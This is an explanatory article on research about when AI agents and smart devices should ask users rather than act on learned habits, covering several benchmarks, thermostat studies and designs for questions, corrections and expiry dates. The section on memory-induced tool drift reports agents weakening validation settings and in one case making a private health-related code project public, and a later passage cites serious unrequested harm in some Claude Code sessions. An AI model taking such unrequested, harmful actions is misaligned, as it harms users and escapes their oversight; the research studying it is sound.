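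The agent noted that the history showed frequent morning runs, decided that this matched the request, and started recording a run.

The log contained dated evidence of the change, so this was not a silent break. The agent reached the same answer that plain counting would have given. Exponential forgetting is a one-line formula and far less capable than the agent, but it would have avoided this mistake. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, eight contrary workouts in a row lower the estimate for running from 1 to 0.43, below the heater's threshold of 0.5.

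A couple of weeks of cycling might have been an exception, such as training for a single event, and the agent could have checked quickly by asking "The coastal ride again?" But Ning and colleagues class the workout as inferable, so their measure would have counted this question as unnecessary and lowered the agent's precision. The measure suits details that are either clear from the log or missing from it, but it is too strict about questions when a habit has recently changed.

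In ten of the benchmark's tasks, the user's recent behaviour departs from an older pattern. In another eleven, the request contradicts the habit, as when someone who usually takes the cheapest taxi asks for a premium one. In both groups, the agents got fewer personal details right than they did overall, with no comparable drop in the actions they completed.

The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in the thirteen tasks where the preferred option was unavailable. A sold-out product interrupts an agent's plan, but nothing stops it from recording a run for someone who now cycles. Even when agents met an obstacle, they didn't always ask a question. When one agent couldn't find the ribeye steak from an earlier order, it tried ten different searches, although the user would have accepted a New York strip.

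### Does telling agents to ask solve the problem?

Ning and colleagues also tried adding a clarification phase. Before starting the task, the agent had to look through the request and the log, identify what it could not determine from the log, and ask about it.

| | Sonnet 5 without the phase | Sonnet 5 with it | Qwen3.8-27B without it | Qwen3.8-27B with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully successful | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
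| Asking recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Asking precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Inferable details right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |

The phase worked, but it also made the agents ask many more unnecessary questions. Assuming there are 113 ask-only details, Sonnet 5's requests for information rose from 48 to 226, and the number of unnecessary requests rose from 19 to 130. It completed 19 more tasks, or about one for every nine extra requests.

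Whether the clarification phase is worthwhile depends on the task. The earlier preheating example assigned a penalty of 0.2 to a question and 2 to heating an empty room. Nine requests would add up to 1.8, so the phase would be barely worthwhile if a failed task were as bad as heating an empty room, but clearly worthwhile for flights, where a failure is worse.

The last row of the table, which matters most for habits, shows that the phase hardly changed how often Sonnet 5 got inferable details right. Sonnet 5 was told to ask about details it couldn't determine from the log, but an agent that is confident in an outdated habit treats the log as sufficient and doesn't ask. Asking more questions therefore fixed the missing dates and party sizes, but it probably would not have fixed the morning workout.

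Giving the agents more history did not solve the problem either. Qwen3.8-27B's score on inferable details rose from 35% to 63% when it could read the 50 most relevant events, but adding more events did not raise it further. With more history, it also asked fewer questions. Many of those it dropped were unnecessary, but its asking recall, the share of necessary questions it asked, fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. This is a concern for assistants that can read a user's mail, photos and calendar, because a longer record may make them less likely to ask about things it does not contain.

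The results have clear limits. All 130 tasks concern the same invented person, whose preferences may be easier or harder to infer than most people's. Only ten tasks test changed preferences, so each one counts for ten percentage points of that score. The simulated user answers every question patiently, so the test can't show how soon a real person would get tired of them. The researchers tested no OpenAI models, and the four developers whose models they did test now have newer ones, which may ask better questions. The scoring seems sound. Human reviewers found 86 of 89 of the simulated user's answers accurate and to the point, and they agreed with the automatic judge on about 96% of the scoring criteria.

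### Other tests of agents and habits

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice between acting, asking and waiting more directly. In 64 of its tasks on a simulated Android phone, the user doesn't request anything. The agent has to choose based on the time, the place, what is on the screen and a log of past behaviour. Each situation occurs with four different users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Ordering a coffee when the user arrives at the office in the morning may be right for one of them and unwelcome for another. If the agent asks and the user says no, it also has to drop the idea.

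On these tasks, 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were misjudgements about whether to step in. That figure includes both acting when the agent should have waited and waiting when it should have acted, so it can't be used to tell which was more common. The benchmark also has 86 vague requests, such as ordering lunch without naming a dish or an app. On those, 93.8% of Sonnet 4.6's errors came from poor clarification or from satisfying only some of the user's preferences. Models that did well on explicit instructions fell below 50% when they had to work out preferences or decide when to intervene.

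*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers longer periods. It simulates 56 users, with more than 2,000 preferences between them, who need help with deliveries, local services and travel. Between tasks, some preferences appear, end or change. The agent has to notice this from new conversations and from browsing and order records, many of which are irrelevant. As in iPrefBench, the changes leave traces in the record, so neither benchmark tests a silent break, where the agent could find out only by asking the user.

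The best agent in this test, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded about 50% of the time, and succeeded on all four attempts for only 34% of tasks. Scores were much lower on tasks where the agent had to notice that information was missing and find it. The Claude models averaged 46.0 on ordinary tasks and 27.4 on these, while DeepSeek's models averaged 44.1 and 27.8.

How an agent stored its history also affected its success rate. Opus 4.6 did best when it could read the full history. Its success rate fell to 45% when it worked from notes it had kept, and to 43% when a search tool picked out past records for it. Assistants that serve someone for years will probably have to rely on notes or searches, so their success rates may be closer to these lower figures.

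These tests differ on how much it helps agents to know the user's preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* gave agents the true preferences, but the Claude models' average rose only to 51.2. The agents often neglected what the user liked and chose something popular or highly rated. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect with agents that used websites. The best agent succeeded on 82.9% of tasks when it was told the relevant preference, but no agent exceeded 15.6% when it had to infer preferences from past browsing.

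Some of this disagreement comes from the set-up. In Shin and colleagues' study, a search picked two past sessions, and a small language model summarised what their screenshots suggested about the user. The agents relied on this summary rather than the whole history, so a weak summary would lower the score however good the main agent was. People who looked at the same sessions identified the preference 86% of the time, which shows that the information was there. The 15.6% is therefore better evidence against that way of reading a history than against the agents themselves.

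### What people want when a preference is in doubt

These benchmarks assume that the researchers know when an agent should ask. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption with people in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*. They call a preference *established* if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, *uncertain* if the evidence is ambiguous, and *revised* if newer evidence has replaced it. In their example, a woman first tells the assistant that she likes savoury food, later talks about trying nearby bakeries, and finally mentions that she now enjoys sweet things.

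Annotators read 500 conversations in five languages and chose between replies that acted on the user's old preference, asked an open question, checked whether the preference still held, offered options without committing, or acknowledged the change and adjusted. Eight language models then had to write their own replies in such conversations. In a separate test, the models only had to pick a suitable reply from four candidates.

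| State of the preference | Annotators' choices that acted on it | Models' replies that mainly acted on it | Suitable replies when models picked from four | Suitable replies when models wrote their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 83.5% | 47.9% |

People's choices were close to those given by the calculation of harms and gains. They chose a reply that asked about the preference only 4% of the time when it was established, and 55% of the time when it was uncertain. The models mostly acted on the old preference in all three states.

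The models could usually recognise a suitable reply but often did not write one. Picking at random would have given 50%, so scores above 80% show that they were not just guessing. When the researchers told a model which kind of reply to give, it did so 95% of the time. Like the agents on the simulated phone, the models mainly had trouble deciding what kind of reply the situation needed.

Dey and colleagues could not fix this with better prompts. They tried explaining the options, supplying the user's true preference history, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples, and generating five replies and keeping the best. Examples helped most, but they raised the share of suitable replies by only 4.7% for revised preferences and lowered it by 3.4% for established ones. The prompts mostly made the models more cautious about everything. Training was more effective. Four smaller models gave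 suitable replies 65.5% of the time when trained with a reward for matching people's choices in each state, compared with 55.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

About a tenth of the 250 invented users in this benchmark never change their preferences. These no-drift controls matter because a test with only changing users would favour a model that treats every habit as unreliable, and such a model would annoy users with steady habits.

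The study is good evidence about which replies people like to read, but weaker evidence about how often they want an agent to interrupt them, because the annotators judged other people's conversations and didn't have to answer the questions themselves. The models also only talked, and an agent about to spend money has more reason to check an old preference than a chatbot recommending a bakery.

### When a personal habit affects unrelated work

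An agent can also apply a still-correct preference to an unrelated task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that store memories of a user's private life and also do professional work with software tools. In one example, the memory records that the user skims novels. When the agent has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, it sets validation to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

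The study used 105 scenarios of this kind, covering five personal traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each agent did the same task without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed the trait. Across the eight models, neutral memories made 5% to 12% of the critical settings worse, while memories that showed the trait made 38% to 83% worse.

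These figures do not show how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote each scenario up to four times to make the effect on one model, GPT-5.2, as strong as possible. In a fairer check, they swapped the memories between scenarios with the same trait, so that the wording no longer matched the task. The effect persisted but shrank, to 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

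It can also occur with real tools. Dabas and colleagues scanned the descriptions of 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having settings that a personal trait might influence. They then tried to produce the error in samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 and 3 of them. If these samples are representative, about 14% of all the tools are vulnerable to a determined attempt. In one case the agent made a private code project public, exposing software subject to US health-privacy rules. (The researchers worked with copies of the tools, so this didn't affect a real project.)

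Part of the cause is that memory systems often drop the context of what they store, so a remark about choosing cheap flights becomes a general instruction to choose whatever is cheap. The record loses the condition that made the habit sensible, as with the heater that learned "weekdays at half past six" instead of "when it is freezing".

Even when the agents were free to write to the user before using a tool, they mostly went ahead without asking whether a preference applied. Users are unlikely to correct a wrongly applied preference, because they typically don't see the individual settings an agent chooses.

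The defences that Dabas and colleagues tried helped only partly. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% for neutral memories. A separate filter removed all the misleading memories from the 105 scenarios, where private life and work have nothing in common. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept 61% of the memories that mattered and let through 10% of those that didn't. One of those cases involved a user who follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which matters when planning meals because it implies that the user is vegetarian. A filter can easily miss that connection.

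### How often agents stop to ask in practice

All these results come from simulations, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as its users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%.

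People also changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. New users let it work without their approval of each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong, which works only if they are watching.

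These results are more encouraging than those from the simulated phone, but the two are hard to compare. Anthropic counted how often Claude Code asked questions but did not know how often it should have asked, and it acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Programming may also make it easier to recognise when to ask. The user has just typed a request and is often still at the keyboard, and a wrong assumption may soon cause a test to fail, whereas an agent that books the usual restaurant for the wrong number of people gets no error message. To measure asking recall in real use, researchers would have to ask users afterwards which details the agent had wrongly assumed.

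## How can asking be made cheap and a wrong guess easy to undo?

iPrefBench's clarification phase got agents to ask for most of the details they were missing, but also made them ask many questions they didn't need to. Designers can make questions less of a burden, and they can make wrong guesses easier to notice and reverse, so that the system needs to ask less often.

### Marking an exception

The earliest way to prevent a mistake is to keep the system from learning from an unusual input. After a Nest treated temperature changes made for a pregnant daughter's visit as a daily preference, Yang and Newman proposed *exception flagging*. The thermostat would keep learning from ordinary adjustments, and users would mark only those it should ignore. This suits a device whose actions people mostly don't notice, since they are unlikely to sit through a training period or check its decisions regularly.

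Flagging holidays could help the bathroom heater a lot. With λ = 0.9, the heater takes almost three working weeks to recover from a five-day holiday. If the family flags the holiday, the estimate doesn't change.

Yang and Newman did not test the idea, and they doubted that people could always tell at the time that an action was exceptional. It might be easier in retrospect, but they did not know when or how to ask people to look back. If someone flagged the first five mornings of a new job as temporary, the heater would take twelve contrary mornings to stop instead of seven. The system could limit the delay by keeping flagged mornings on a separate list and asking the user about them if the list grows.

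### What a question costs

The burden of a question depends partly on when it arrives. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, describe a Microsoft research system that decided whether to interrupt people with messages. It used calendars, microphones and cameras to estimate how busy someone was, then calculated

net value of interrupting = value of knowing now − value of knowing later − cost of disruption

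If the result was negative, the system delayed the message. Settings that users could adjust determined how much disruption counted in the formula, so the formula worked well only if those settings were accurate.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the burden of questions from AI agents:

cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model scores each question from 0 to 1 on reading effort and avoidability. A question is hard to read if it is long, uses a lot of jargon or combines several requests. It is avoidable if the agent could have found the answer itself, as when it asks a customer to confirm their only order. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges agreed with the formula about which took more effort in 75% of cases, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%.

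The researchers then compared ways of limiting questions, using eight models and simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked:

| Method | Task reward (out of 100) | Attention cost (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| Rule based on the value of information | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Budget of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
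| The same budget, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The budget cut the cost by more than half and the reward by about a tenth. The value-of-information rule, which is close to the calculation in the preheating example, didn't reduce the cost at all. The principle may still be sound, but the rule depends on the agent's estimate of how much an answer would help, and an agent that misjudges what it knows will get that estimate wrong too.

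In the last row, the agent checks each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers and drops it if the answer is already there. This works within one conversation. If an assistant kept its memory for years, the same check would block questions that could reveal an outdated preference, unless old answers expired.

### When people stop reading

A question that is quick to answer is useless if people approve without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they seem to read some requests.

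Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But low stakes don't easily explain why people got worse during the session, because the stakes stayed the same.

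The earlier worked example assumed that a careless user approves one unwanted action in ten. The testers approved more than eight in ten. At that rate, asking is never the best choice for preheating a room or placing an irreversible order, because the question takes effort and stops few unwanted actions. People can probably recognise a wrong destination more easily than a dangerous command, so household questions should catch more mistakes.

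### Timing, batches and defaults

A system that will ask only one question should usually ask it early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task's instructions and gave it to the agent at different points. They cite earlier experiments on people. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well someone does a task, and Mark and colleagues (2008) measured the burden of recovering from a badly timed one.

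The table shows results from the set of tasks where timing mattered most. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
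| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. Judging by these figures, most of the benefit seems to be gone by 30%, though some of the groups were very small. The result for goals is clearer, and whether a habit applies today is a question about the goal, so an agent should settle it before starting. In a separate test of three models that are now old, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, but on average not until 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

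An agent can ask early and keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models an agent that can send a question, continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The user still gets a notification for a withdrawn question but doesn't have to reply. However, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the user's records, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance.

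An agent can also put several questions in one message. Under the formula from Zhang and colleagues, two clear and necessary questions place a burden of 2 on the user if sent separately and at most 2 if sent together. But ten necessary questions in one message would also count as at most 2, which can't be right. Batches make most sense for details of a single task, such as the time and party size for a restaurant booking. People would be tempted to press "keep all" on a monthly list of every habit in the house.

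A proposal with a default answer asks even less of the user. ThermoCoach emailed proposed schedules, and the thermostat went on as before if nobody responded. A missing answer gives the system no new information, so it should do whatever it would do if it couldn't ask. In the worked example, it should act only if the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.09 for showing a route, 0.67 for preheating or 0.95 for the irreversible order, which also needs the user's permission. TomTom's automatic yes easily passes this test for a route, as long as the device doesn't record it as the driver's answer.

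### Robots that ask when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a more formal rule for when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model lists possible next steps, including "an option not listed here", and scores each one. The robot discards options that score below a threshold. If one remains, it acts, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

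The researchers set the threshold with a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. They label the right action in a few hundred example situations and look at the score the model gave it. For a target of 85%, they set the threshold so that the right action passes in about 85% of the examples. In new situations of the same kind, the right action will then be among the remaining options at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, because a worse model leaves more options and the robot asks more often.

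In a test with a real kitchen robot, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials using KnowNo, compared with 81% using a simpler rule with the same planning accuracy. It completed about three quarters of its tasks when it could ask, and about half when it never asked. The researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so an ordinary household should get fewer questions.

The guarantee is weaker for habits than it sounds. It holds only if the person answers correctly and new situations resemble the examples, which may date from before the user's life changed. It is also an average, so if a tenth of a user's preferences have changed, a robot could be wrong about all of them and still meet an 85% target.

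*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extended the method to cases where the robot has no suitable action. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and compares the results with the instruction. If several fit, it asks a question. If none fits, it asks a person to correct its movement by remote control, and it learns from the correction. In a task with a cup, people had to help during about 6% of the robot's steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% for a method that asked for help whenever several versions of the robot's controller disagreed.

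They also found a way to reduce false confidence. A user asked for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and might have been left-handed. But when all the candidate movements put the block in the right-hand hole, the model strongly favoured that hole. The researchers then had the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, before it judged the movements. A log full of trips to the office could make a car's predictions overconfident in the same way. Listing "office", "working from home" and "appointment" first might help, if the car gave the alternatives realistic probabilities.

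Another approach is to retrain the planner. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model for use with the conformal method and reports that robots then need substantially less help.

### A notice that names the habit

When a system does act, it can show which habit it is acting on. For the heater, the phone might show "Heating on because you usually shower at 6:45 on weekdays", with buttons for "Not today" and "Stop doing this". The buttons let the user distinguish an exception from a lasting change, so the system doesn't have to infer which one the user meant by an override.

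Yang and Newman observed that people rarely wanted to understand their thermostat until something went wrong. They suggest *incidental intelligibility*, which means placing small explanations in things people are already doing. Liz, for example, kept turning her thermostat down from 83°F without checking the schedule. A line on the display reading "83°F comes from the schedule you chose in August" would have explained the temperature when it was annoying her.

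*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a design framework for AI agents, also recommends showing users an agent's inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions. Neither proposal includes an experiment, so the case for notices rests mainly on stories like Liz's. A notice every morning would probably become as easy to ignore as a question every morning. It is better to show notices when a habit is new, when the evidence for it has weakened, or when somebody touches the controls.

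### Corrections for an agent that is confidently wrong

All the methods for deciding when to ask can fail when a preference changes, because a system that is still confident in the old preference won't ask. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested what happens when users can also correct the agent afterwards.

Their agent keeps written notes about each user. Before acting, it looks for a relevant note, and if it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks. If it acts wrongly, the user corrects it, and it adds a note or rewrites an old one. For example, Kate asks for a drink on three days. On the first, the agent asks what she likes, and she says Coke. On the second, it brings Coke, but she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third, she is sleepy and it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee. The agent asked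 only on the first day because on the other two it had a note that seemed to apply.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated shoppers. The agents first learned each user's preferences, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again from the same requests, and gave them a second test. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each agent got right.

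| Agent | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household robot task, the agent that could only ask did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It rarely asked during the second round of learning, even though it was often wrong. In the shopping task, however, the same kind of agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. Shopping agents could also decline to buy anything, so an outdated note may sometimes have led to the right answer by ruling out every product.

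Corrections produced most of the improvement in both settings. Adding questions raised the robot's score after the change by only half a point, which is within the margin of error. Questions helped mainly earlier, when the agent knew nothing about the user and would otherwise have had to learn by making mistakes.

Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent of this kind needs corrections. Suppose a preference changes once, on a random day, and the requests look the same before and after. An agent that is sure of its memory doesn't ask, and if it also can't learn from corrections, it can't find out when the change happened. The best it can do is pick a day in advance to switch, which leads to at least about T/4 mistakes on average over T days. In a working year of 250 days, that is about 62 mistakes, compared with one for an agent that learns from its first correction.

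The proof covers only agents that ask when they are unsure. An agent that also asked at fixed intervals could discover the change without first making a mistake, which is the reason to re-confirm old habits.

The result also depends on the user correcting every mistake. If a user corrects one mistake in five, the agent makes five on average before it learns of the change, and if they correct one in twenty, it makes twenty. In a silent break, the user never corrects the agent. The simulated users always objected, and their corrections were usually clear, but real people may pour the tea away without telling the agent.

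A spoken correction is still much better evidence than turning a dial, because it can include the reason. "I prefer coffee now" can replace a note at once, while the heater with λ = 0.9 needs seven overrides. Learning that fast is risky if the correction was an exception. When a correction is unclear, the agent could ask, "Just today, or from now on?" This lets the user flag an exception after the fact, when they have already noticed the problem.

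### Undo, delays and expiry dates

An undo button should make clear whether it reverses only today's action or also changes the habit. One of Yang and Newman's participants deleted the temporary adjustments that his Nest had memorised, and found that it stopped learning. He didn't understand why and thought it was probably his own fault. After an experience like that, people may be reluctant to correct a system again.

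Undo also can't take back a payment or a message that somebody has read. Claude Code's automatic check lets safe actions go ahead and aims to block destructive or irreversible ones. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 2.4% of those with the automatic check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

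A delay before an irreversible action gives the user time to object. In the worked example, a wrong order carries a penalty of 20. If the user catches nine in ten wrong orders before the shop sends them, and cancelling is easy, the average penalty falls to about 2, the same as for preheating an empty room. If they catch half, it falls only to 10, and the system still has to be 98% sure before it orders without asking. A delay therefore helps only if the user sees the notice in time. Horvitz and colleagues describe a technique that could help, called *bounded deferral*, in which the device sets a deadline for delivering a message and looks for a good moment to interrupt before then.

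Expiry dates are the remedy for a habit that nobody corrects, because they don't depend on the user noticing a mistake. When a stored habit reaches its date, the system asks again before acting on it. It shouldn't delete the habit, which may be seasonal. The right period is hard to choose, as the earlier calculation of re-confirmation intervals showed. The system also shouldn't renew the date automatically after every day without a complaint, since a habit that nobody complains about would then never expire. An expiry date might also have helped the agent that could only ask questions, since an expired note would have given it a reason to ask.

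### One commute from start to finish

Suppose Ana drives to her office at eight every weekday. Her car has learned to warm the cabin at 7:45, show the route when she gets in and, as she has authorised, pay for a parking space near the office.

In March her brother is in hospital, and she visits him every morning for a week. On Monday the car shows the route to work, and she changes it to the hospital. The screen shows "Just this week?" and she taps yes. The car leaves the five trips out of its record of her commute, and the following Monday it shows the route to work again. It doesn't pay for any parking during the hospital week because it makes nonrefundable payments only once she is on her way to work.

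In May she starts working from home on Thursdays. On the first Thursday, the car warms up but she doesn't drive it. Her phone shows "Warming the car because you usually leave at eight", but she is in the shower and misses it. She could be ill, so the car doesn't change its schedule after one missed trip. After a second, it checks her calendar, which doesn't explain the change. The next Wednesday evening, when she plugs the car in with her phone in her hand, it sends her the question "Driving to the office tomorrow?" If she ignored it, the car would stay cold, because the estimated chance that she drives on Thursdays has fallen below the threshold for preheating. She answers that she now works from home on Thursdays, and the car updates its schedule for Thursdays only.

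In September her employer lets everyone start at nine. Ana would like the extra hour, but she keeps leaving at eight because the car is warm by then and that has always been the routine. Every trip matches the prediction and she never presses undo, so the log contains no sign that anything has changed. When the habit expires in November, the car displays a prompt to keep or change the eight o'clock departure, and she changes it to nine.
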